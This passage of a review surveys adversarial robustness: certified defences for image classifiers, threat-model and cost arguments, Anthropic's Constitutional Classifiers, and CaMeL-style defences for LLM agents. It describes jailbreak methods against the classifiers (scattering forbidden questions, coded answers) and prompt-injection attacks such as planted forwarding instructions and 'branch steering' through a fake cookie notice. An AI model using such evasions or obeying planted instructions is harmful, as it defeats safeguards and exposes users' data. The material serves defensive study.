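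This voting takes a lot of computation. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual number of noisy copies as 10,000 or 100,000 per picture. One diffusion-based method, using 10,000 copies, took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet picture on one graphics processor. Lei and colleagues combined cleaning and classification in one network and report an average 85-fold cut in computation compared with an earlier diffusion method. The votes are independent, so many processors can also share the work. Even so, 10,000 predictions per input is a lot for a system that has to react quickly or serve millions of users.

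The guarantee also has a small chance of being false, because the program estimates *p*A from a sample of votes. Hedayatnia and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error. At that level, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies shows only that *p*A is at least about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 1.60 when σ is 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 1.91. More noise would raise it further but make the pictures harder to recognise.

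### How large the certified changes are

An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers only small changes to each number if the attacker can change the whole picture. Changing each of *n* numbers by ε gives a total ℓ2 change of ε√*n*, so an ℓ2 radius of *r* guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only *r*/√*n*. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, that is about 3/255, compared with the usual test budget of 8/255. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 numbers, it is about 0.4/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. But the same certificate also guarantees that changing a single colour value by 64% of its full range won't alter the label.

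*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits earlier work with reaching state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates by converting ℓ2 ones. However, to cover the usual ℓ∞ budgets, a certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and about 6.1 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image.

The strongest recent results fall well short of these radii. The table gives the figures of Hu and colleagues for Lipschitz networks and of Hedayatnia and colleagues for smoothing:

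| Dataset and method | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 1.0 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, Lipschitz | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, Lipschitz | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
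| ImageNet, smoothing | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 3.0 | 68% | 29% |

On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz network is far more accurate on ordinary pictures, but smoothing certifies more pictures at larger radii. Smoothing has improved slowly at small radii. In the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, a smoothing method from 2019 still led at radii of 0.25, with 74.9%, and 0.5, with 63.4%. They used the same older network design for every smoothing method on CIFAR-10, which makes the comparison fair but may understate what a modern network could do.

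On ImageNet, smoothing is well ahead at a radius of 1.0, perhaps partly because Hedayatnia and colleagues started from a large pretrained classifier and diffusion model. They tested only 100 pictures because certification is so slow, so the 64% could be off by nine percentage points in either direction. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 of the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set. The lead at 1.0 is much too large to be sampling error, but differences of a few points between smoothing methods mean little.

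Adversarial training looks much better than smoothing in ℓ∞. The smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier's ℓ2 radius of 1.0, which it certifies for 46.6% of images, converts to an ℓ∞ radius of about 4.6/255. The best adversarially trained network keeps 75.28% accuracy under known attacks at 8/255. Part of this gap reflects a real difference in robustness and part reflects what current methods cannot prove, but nobody can tell how large each part is without better attacks or better proofs. The conversion also puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because it was designed for ℓ2 changes.

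### Patches, malware and text

A proof needs an exact description of what the attacker may do. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person". A second model could judge whether two pictures are similar, but an attacker might fool that model too. Researchers have therefore looked for other kinds of change they can describe exactly.

A researcher can describe a rotation by its angle and try to prove that no rotation up to a set limit changes the label a model gives an image. A certificate for 10° would cover all smaller rotations, but not the 20° rotation that helped to fool Mądry and colleagues' digit network.

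A patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, can change a small area completely. If a 30 by 30 patch turns black pixels white, the ℓ2 change is about 52, far beyond any radius in the table. A vote can still give a guarantee if each voter sees only part of the picture. Suppose a classifier labels 50 strips separately, "panda" wins by 35 votes to 15, and a patch of the permitted size can touch at most six strips. The attacker can flip at most six votes, which leaves "panda" ahead by 29 to 21, so the label stays the same whatever is on the patch. The guarantee covers one patch of that size anywhere in the picture, but a larger patch or several patches could touch more strips.

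The same reasoning applies to files. Saha and colleagues (2024) certified a malware classifier using derandomized smoothing, a method based on this kind of vote. If each voter sees one section of a program, an attacker who changes one short stretch of bytes can affect only a few votes. But an attacker who rewrites code throughout the program can affect all of them, so the guarantee no longer applies.

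For text, Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) that measures a change by counting insertions, deletions and replacements. One pass through the classifier gives the number of these edits a text can take without its label changing. A certificate for two edits would cover two typing errors or substitutions, but not a reworded paragraph with the same meaning.

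Edit certificates fit language-model prompts poorly. A jailbreak may have no harmless original from which to count edits, and a prompt injection may add several sentences. A language model can also give many acceptable answers to the same request, so it is unclear what the certificate should keep constant. A filter that labels prompts "allowed" or "forbidden" is easier to certify, but the certificate would cover only small edits to prompts that the filter already labels correctly. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues hoped that transformers with a Lipschitz limit might lead to some guarantees for language models, but such transformers still have no comparable certificates. The most practical guarantees for language models may come from limiting what a fooled model can do.

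### What certificates are worth

Cullen and colleagues first object that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, although it is commonly described as giving the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two distances are the same only if the original input is genuine and the model has classified it correctly, which researchers know in a test but operators usually do not. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a panda so that the model labels it "gibbon", the altered picture can still have a certificate, which then guarantees that small changes will not restore the correct label.

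The existence of a certificate is not evidence that an input is genuine or that its label is right. For example, a useless classifier might give every picture the same label with a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5 and a probability of 0.25 for the runner-up, every picture would get a certified radius of about 0.34.

Mangal and colleagues had addressed much of this problem two years earlier. Suppose an attacker can change a picture by at most 0.5, and the altered picture that reaches the model has a certified radius of 0.64. The original is within 0.5 of the altered picture, so the model must give both the same label. The operator therefore knows that the attack did not change the label, even without seeing the original. An attack on a certified input can succeed only if it changed the input by more than the certified radius.

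Cullen and colleagues accept that the label cannot change if the attacker stays within the budget, but they doubt whether an operator can know that attackers will do so. A real attacker has no reason to respect an ℓ2 limit, and can rotate the picture or choose changes that are small in another norm. The argument by Mangal and colleagues seems decisive for anyone who has a good reason to assume a limit, but it proves little about security for anyone who chose the limit because it is customary.

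Using certificates in this way also has a drawback, because a system would have to reject inputs without a sufficient certificate or pass them to a person. At a radius of 0.14, Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network certifies 81.7% of pictures with the correct label, against a clean accuracy of 92.7%. The system would therefore reject or pass on 11% of ordinary pictures even though the network had classified them correctly. Attackers could also cause rejections on purpose, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. The original picture needs a radius of 0.28 to guarantee a correct answer despite an attack of size 0.14, because the attack can reduce the radius by half. The network certifies only 68.6% of pictures at that radius.

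Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend that only trusted people should see them. This seems a smaller problem, because an attacker with full knowledge of the model can usually calculate the certificates anyway, and no change within a valid radius can succeed. The certificates could still save an attacker time in finding a larger change that works.

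Their most practical worry is that the word "guaranteed" may lead people to assume a model is secure and neglect other protections. This is plausible, though they do not test it with users. For example, a buyer told that a classifier has 64% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 would have to calculate that, on a 224 by 224 picture, the guarantee covers changes to every colour value only if each change is at most about 0.7/255.

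Like Carlini and colleagues, Mangal and colleagues defend robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement. They add that methods developed for it have helped researchers certify robustness to other changes, such as rotations. But meeting this requirement is not a good reason to trust a classifier.

Within its budget, a certificate is the most general defence there is, because it holds against every attack algorithm, but the choice of budget depends on the deployment. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to keep developing certificates, but to design the guarantees for the threat a particular system faces, test them on more varied data, and report enough about how much computing each method needs for users to choose between them. They also want researchers to explain what a radius means in context. Two inputs a distance of 2 apart might be nearly identical in one dataset, while in another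 a radius of 2 might include examples of several classes. For a malware detector, this would mean asking what a malware author can change while keeping the program working, and then trying to prove that as many of those changes as possible leave the detector's label unchanged.

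## The case for fitting the defence to the deployment

Nobody can choose a sensible perturbation budget without knowing something about the deployment. Some researchers go further and argue that calling a model robust means little until someone has specified where it will run, who would attack it and how serious an error would be.

### What attackers are free to change

By 2018, most research on defences assumed that an attacker receives a randomly chosen input and can alter it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this assumption in well over fifty papers and looked for a real product whose attackers would have to work that way. They found no convincing example. The attackers they could imagine had much more freedom:

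| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with undetectable changes | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | Wearing a disguise to get past face recognition and guards |
| Anything that does a particular job | Spam that carries an advertisement, or malware that still runs |
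| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Papers on defences often used the example of a stop sign that someone has subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down. They therefore doubt that carmakers should want a classifier that resists subtle changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

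Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' digit network, which classifies 88% of digits correctly under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When the attacker could change anything except the digit and a narrow margin around it, accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read the digits. A simpler attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, required no knowledge of the network and fooled it in a median of only six tries. These changes far exceed the 0.3 limit, but someone attacking an image filter only needs to keep the picture recognisable, so the 88% is a poor guide for anyone building such a filter.

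An attacker who will accept any error can submit unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong, and a robust model with lower clean accuracy makes this easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that developers should assume a loss of clean accuracy makes a system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both this paper and the panda paper, disagreed in a section of his own, arguing that it matters more whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. Each view seems right for a different kind of attacker. Someone who needs one particular video to get past a filter gains little from the filter's random mistakes on other videos.

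In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached similar conclusions after attacking deployed systems with millions of users. The researchers had full access to the code and models. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. Even with full access, their attacks seldom worked the first time, so they suggest that a system should stop responding to someone who sends several bad inputs in a row. Tests of a model on its own don't measure this protection. The paper doesn't name the systems or give figures, which makes its findings hard to check, but few researchers who publish on this subject have had such access.

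### The price of an error

In an invented example, a payment company is considering replacing its fraud detector with a robust one that would wrongly block 50,000 more payments a day. Each wrongly blocked payment costs the company $1, so the extra errors would cost $50,000 a day. The robust model would stop 100 attacks a day that now succeed and cost the company $100 each, saving $10,000 a day. The company would therefore lose $40,000 a day by switching.

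Suppose instead that each successful attack costs $1 million, as it might at a bank that handles large transfers. The same 100 attacks a day would then cost $100 million, and the robust model would pay for itself if it stopped one attack every 20 days. If each successful attack killed someone, the choice would be between 100 deaths a day and about $18 million a year in extra errors, and hardly anyone would keep the ordinary model. The robust model is equally robust in all three cases. But in a system where attacks can kill, ordinary errors may be dangerous too, and $1 would then be far too low an estimate of what each one costs.

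Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this kind of comparison into a formula. *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* is the share of predictions that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes no more errors under attack than it does otherwise. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when:

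*z* = *A* × *p*

If an undefended model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of predictions, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a result from Kannan and colleagues in which a robust image classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs *r* times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives:

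*z* = *A* × *rp* / (1 − *p* + *rp*)

With attacks still at 1% and *r* = 10, the robust model can lose 8.7 points, more than the average loss of 7.9 points that Bunzel found on CIFAR-10. A ratio of ten is not unusual. Raff and colleagues themselves give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest customer may pay it back, but a fraudster may move the money abroad, so the costs differ by orders of magnitude.

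They add the cost of training, which they say can easily be 100 to over 1,000 times that of an ordinary model. This seems high compared with the ninefold increase per iteration that Bartoldson and colleagues calculated, although larger networks and datasets add to that. The formula also treats the frequency of attacks as fixed. Attacks may become more frequent once attackers learn that a model is easy to fool, so a low rate today is weak evidence that the rate will be low next year.

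### When a robust model is needed

The stronger part of Raff and colleagues' argument is that both attackers and defenders have alternatives. An attacker who can alter a hospital's scans without anyone noticing could more easily alter the patient's record. Malware authors can buy "packing" tools that disguise a program's contents, so they don't need to compute adversarial examples. Attacks also succeed less often without full knowledge of the model. In a study by Richards and colleagues (2021), the success rate of such attacks in realistic settings was at most 33%, compared with 100% with full knowledge.

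Defenders can make attacks harder without changing the model. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a security key before someone can use a system, adding rules written by people, and retraining every few months so that old attacks stop working. They also recommend carefully checking randomly chosen predictions to estimate how common attacks are. If a company checked 3,000 predictions and found no attacks, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of predictions involved attacks, provided its staff could recognise an attack.

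In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government office's face recognition system and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and then sign invoices with a cryptographic key. A more robust face classifier might have stopped this fraud, but the office would still have relied on faces as proof of identity.

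They conclude that most companies do not currently need robust models, with exceptions for governments and their suppliers, organisations such as banks where an attack could be very profitable, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. Their cases suggest that a company may also want a robust model if a security breach has exposed the model or its training data, or if the company distributes the model in software that customers can take apart. Someone with a copy of the model can test attacks on it without the company knowing.

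This conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. Raff and colleagues think companies should at least plan for robustness in the long term, because attackers will turn to the model once other weaknesses become harder to exploit. They also acknowledge that they used their own judgement to rate how likely and costly different attacks are. A company could use their method and reach a different answer.

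### Programs, records and stickers

When a company does need a robust model, knowledge of the domain can make the model easier to defend. Malware has to keep working, so its author can't make most random changes to its bytes but can still rewrite it in an enormous number of ways. A defence that assumes the author changes only a limited number of features would miss many of these rewrites. Gilmer and colleagues note that sophisticated malware authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that decrypts it.

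Adding material to a program is usually easier than removing something it needs. Researchers evaded Cylance's antivirus product by adding strings to malicious files. They had found the strings in the product's list of trusted software, and the detector treated them as evidence that a file was safe. Spammers had used much the same trick, padding emails with innocent words. Raff and colleagues consider this a case where robust machine learning is one of the few workable remedies.

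Non-negative networks, a design by Fleshman and colleagues (2019), have been cited as a successful defence for malware detection. In these networks, evidence can raise a file's malware score but never lower it. Suppose a detector blocks files that score above 5, and a malicious file scores 8. If adding harmless strings can subtract 4, the file's score drops to 4 and it gets through. In a non-negative network, adding these strings can't lower the score, however many the attacker uses. But the detector can no longer use signs that a file is harmless, which may lead to more false alarms. An attacker can also still remove or disguise the suspicious parts.

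Malware can also evade a detector without any such change. *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, a University of Maryland dissertation, reports that detectors trained on how programs behave in a sandbox, a controlled test environment, did poorly on behaviour recorded on real computers. Adversarial training on altered sandbox recordings would not necessarily help, and the developer may get more protection from using more realistic recordings.

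In fraud detection, the fields of a record often depend on one another. Suppose a customer has made four payments today totalling $200, so the average is $50. A generic attack might lower the average to $45 and leave the other fields unchanged, but no real set of payments could produce that record, and a simple check would reject it. A fraudster could get an average of $45 by making a fifth payment of $25, but that would also change the total to $225 and the number of payments to five. Training against impossible records may reduce accuracy without stopping any real fraud. Testing with them can overstate the model's vulnerability by including attacks that nobody could carry out, and may also understate it by missing a realistic attack that changes several fields at once.

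A sticker or other physical object has to fool a camera from different distances and angles and in different light. Evtimov and colleagues found that in video of such an object, the model's output was close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others. They suggest treating this inconsistency as a sign of an attack. An attacker can respond by designing the sticker to work under many simulated conditions, but that takes more effort than changing a picture file. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about a printed patch worn on a hat to avoid face recognition. The patch worked much less well on models other than the one it was made for, and a guard could see it.

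Attackers can also use ordinary images. Evtimov and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers projected pictures of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road, and made a car with driver-assistance software stop or leave its lane. The car had recognised the pictures correctly. Its designers needed a way to tell a projected pedestrian from a real one, which robustness to small changes in an image does not provide.

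### Constitutional Classifiers

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot study every deployment, but it can concentrate on one class of harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content.

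The developers' "constitution" is a list of allowed and forbidden subjects in plain language. It might allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate examples of both kinds, and other programs translate, reword and disguise them with known jailbreak methods. The developers train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the chatbot's answer as it is being written and stops it partway if the score gets too high.

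The aim is to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise would need many detailed and reliable answers to make a weapon, so occasional leaks matter less. Preventing universal jailbreaks is much easier than preventing every forbidden answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and estimate that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. This error was outside the models, like many of the faults that Evtimov and colleagues found.

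The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and used 23.7% more computation. The 405 attackers did not test this later version, so these figures do not show that it would have withstood 3,000 hours of attacks.

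*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes ways around the older design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless-looking text, or get the chatbot to answer in a code that made no sense without the request. Since the output classifier never saw the request, it could miss the meaning. These attacks also made the chatbot less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack reduced its accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

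Anthropic then tried an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It worked better but cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. A two-stage version saved money by checking everything with a small classifier and passing only about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half of an unprotected model's detail:

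| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The jailbreak counts are small. Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, attackers would have found two or fewer jailbreaks in it about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and test questions changed for the two-stage version. The new design seems likely to be an improvement because it corrects a known fault, but the table is weak evidence of how large the improvement is.

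The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the chatbot already produces as it writes. It needs about one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations. In more than 1,700 hours, no attacker found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. The reward programme had not found one for the two-stage version either, but outside experts found one with automated tools and a lot of effort. The researchers who reported these results all work for Anthropic, so similar tests by outsiders would be valuable.

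Even so, the drawbacks are much smaller than those of robust image classifiers. A defence against one class of harm can leave nearly all other conversations alone, so the developer can make it strict without making the chatbot much less useful. The method is also fairly general. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, describes the same arrangement of a probe that uses little compute followed by a classifier that uses more, and traces the idea to a face detector from 2001. Constitutional Classifiers block only specific kinds of content, but their developers hope they will stop new jailbreak methods.

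### The cost of tailoring

Tailored defences need people who understand both the business and the attacks, and these people are scarce. Raff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. They take this as a reason not to start with robust models, but a company without such staff may also struggle to assess its risks. A small company may be better off with an imperfect general defence that comes with the model if it has nobody to build a tailored one.

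Companies will repeat much of this work unless they share methods. With Constitutional Classifiers, a developer can write a new list of forbidden subjects and generate new training data without redesigning the system, although testing still takes many hours. Fraud departments could likewise share software that checks records while keeping their own rules. But systems that share components also share the weaknesses of those components. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that dependence on widely used tools, services and data will make it harder for defenders to choose their protections in advance.

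A tailored defence can also fail because its designers imagined the wrong attacker. Anthropic's older classifiers had such a gap, even though their designers had tried to block coded requests. General defences can fail in the same way, as the background attack on the digit network shows. But a company that removed other protections because they seemed unnecessary under its threat model may have no protection left if the threat model is wrong. Developers therefore need to be able to correct mistakes quickly. Evtimov and colleagues found that developers often could not replace a model promptly because other software depended on its exact outputs. They recommend leaving the model unchanged and adding separate defences around it, which developers can update as soon as they discover a new attack.

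The most difficult objection is that people use general-purpose models in ways their developers never listed. Restricting the defence to one class of harm works for weapons because hardly any deployment needs detailed instructions for making them. It works less well for prompt injection. An instruction to forward a document to an outside address may be an attack in one company and a routine task in another, so the model's developer cannot simply forbid it. The company that deploys the model can decide better because it knows which documents the model needs and where they may go, and it can set the model's permissions accordingly.

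## The case for limiting what a fooled model can do

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which act through tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a payment system. A planted instruction that would only spoil a chatbot's answer can make an agent send a file or pay a bill. Some security engineers assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so they design the rest of the system to limit what a fooled model can do.

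*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. It proposes a strict rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. Training the model or filtering its input cannot satisfy this rule, because both only make a successful attack less likely. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) regards a detector that stops 99% of attacks as a failure, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

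This approach is both general and context-specific. The same arrangement of models, tools and checks can protect an email assistant or a booking assistant, but each company has to set its own permissions.

### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, presents a design called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two language models. A privileged model plans the task and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that cannot call tools.

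Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. Willison and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL handles this kind of request:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document and send it to that address.
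2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and gives them to the quarantined model, which has to return its answers in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter stores each answer in a variable and attaches tags that record where the value came from and who may read it. The privileged model never receives the value itself.
4. Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the values and their tags. The policy might allow emails to known colleagues and require the user's approval for any other address.

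If an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to send every file to an outside address, the quarantined model may follow this instruction, but it can only return a wrong name or address. It cannot add a step that collects more files, because the privileged model has already written the program.

The CaMeL paper points out that under Willison's original proposal, an attacker could have stolen the document just by supplying the wrong address. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from the notes, so the policy can block the email or ask the user. An attacker might still replace the document's name with that of another file. If Bob is allowed to read that file, a policy that checks only recipients and readers would allow the email.

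The tags stay with a value through every step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a small programming language that can represent agents, that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the system labels as trusted. Unlike a certificate for an image classifier, this guarantee doesn't depend on a perturbation budget, so it holds even if the attacker rewrites all the untrusted text. However, it doesn't guarantee that the untrusted values are correct.

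### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in office software, banking and travel, with planted instructions for the agent to come across. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's original completion rate there as 67%. Later tests by other researchers found far fewer completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *CapLite* (2026) compared CaMeL with defences of their own, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tried it on newly generated attacks:

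| Test | Successful attacks on CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% without attacks, 31.0% under attack |
| *CapLite* | 20 of 13,935 | Just under 30% under attack |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 2.5% | 27.5% |

The security results agree well. In the newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% succeeded with CaMeL. All the percentages in that test are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that it had about 40 cases and that one attack succeeded against CaMeL.

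The gap between 67% and 30% is harder to explain. The privileged model has to write a working program before it has any of the data. That takes a capable model, and the CapLite study concerned agents built on small ones. The SecureClaw team also had to adapt CaMeL's code to its own test, which may have made CaMeL less effective. Neither team had much reason to tune a competitor's system. Even so, three separate tests with similar results are good evidence that CaMeL can make an agent much less useful.

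Other defences in these tests completed more tasks but stopped fewer attacks. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but a small share of attacks succeeded. In the CapLite comparison, three alternatives completed between 34.9% and 40.6% of tasks under attack and let through between 214 and 676 of the 13,935 attacks. PromptArmor, a filter, kept 90% of tasks working in the newly generated cases, and 7.5% of attacks succeeded. That is only about two more attacks than CaMeL allowed, which is too small a difference to show which is safer. Someone whose agent can do little damage might still prefer a filter because it keeps more tasks working.

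CaMeL also used more tokens than an undefended agent in the CapLite tests, at 93,700 per task compared with 28,000. CapLite used 17,100 and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, so most of CaMeL's token use does not seem necessary for security.

A less rigid planner may leave the agent more useful. FIDES, a Microsoft design, chooses one action at a time and hides untrusted results from the planning model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that FIDES performed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks with a modest loss compared with unprotected agents.

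### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL protects actions much better than it protects text. If the user asks the assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, an instruction planted in the calendar can change the email's text but not its recipient. Tallam and Miller describe a related problem in which the assistant may repeat a planted instruction to forward a file in a summary, and the user may then carry it out by hand. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it gives no protection if the user pastes in text that contains an attack.

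Information can also leak through what the program does. Suppose a program visits a website once for every unit of a secret number. It never sends the number, but anyone who can read the website's log can work it out by counting the visits. Error messages and running times can reveal secrets similarly. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting loops that depend on secret data and making successful and failed operations look the same from outside.

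The design doesn't suit tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the steps. If a user says "do what Anna asks in her email", the privileged model cannot write the program without knowing what Anna wants. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences and found that attacks succeeded far more often on requests that named no action than on more precise ones. The paper notes that people usually leave details to the agent. Agents are therefore hardest to protect when handling the loosely specified requests for which they are most convenient.

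Policies are harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A command to send an email names a recipient, which can be checked against a policy, but a click at a certain position might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting. The privileged model writes a plan with branches for everything it predicts might appear. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop software, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

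An attacker cannot add a step to such a plan but can choose among the steps already in it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model returned the fake notice's position, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site using only actions from the approved plan.

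The design can also lose most of its benefit when moved to another setting. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL-style controls on agents that run shell commands, with 200 attacked tasks for each of five models. The controls produced no measurable fall in attack success. The study limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, but the result suggests that copying the architecture without rethinking the checks may not protect other systems.

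Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules in a large organisation with hundreds of tools. A policy that is too cautious triggers so many approval requests that users stop reading them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds access policies hard to reason about.

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, which makes some rules awkward to express. A security team may require, for example, that the agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that checks the whole program against such rules before it runs. If the program could break a rule, the privileged model receives an example of how this could happen and tries to repair the program. The check also avoids running a long task that a policy would block at the end.

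### Six design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is one of several ways to separate untrusted text from actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, each of which deliberately prevents an agent from doing arbitrary tasks:

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Reacting to results |
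| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads untrusted data | Changing the plan because of the data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Passing on free text from the documents |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted values only as named variables | Planning from their contents |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Inventing new steps partway through |
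| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Using the request's wording in the reply |

Limiting what an agent can do may barely reduce its usefulness on a narrow task. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a malicious file can make the reading model answer "yes, this is an invoice", but it cannot make the agent send other files to a stranger. The attacker gains little, since they could have submitted a fake invoice anyway. A customer-service chatbot that only links to orders and settings pages also works well as an action selector. The limits would hurt a research assistant much more, because it has to decide what to read next from what it has just read.

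Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

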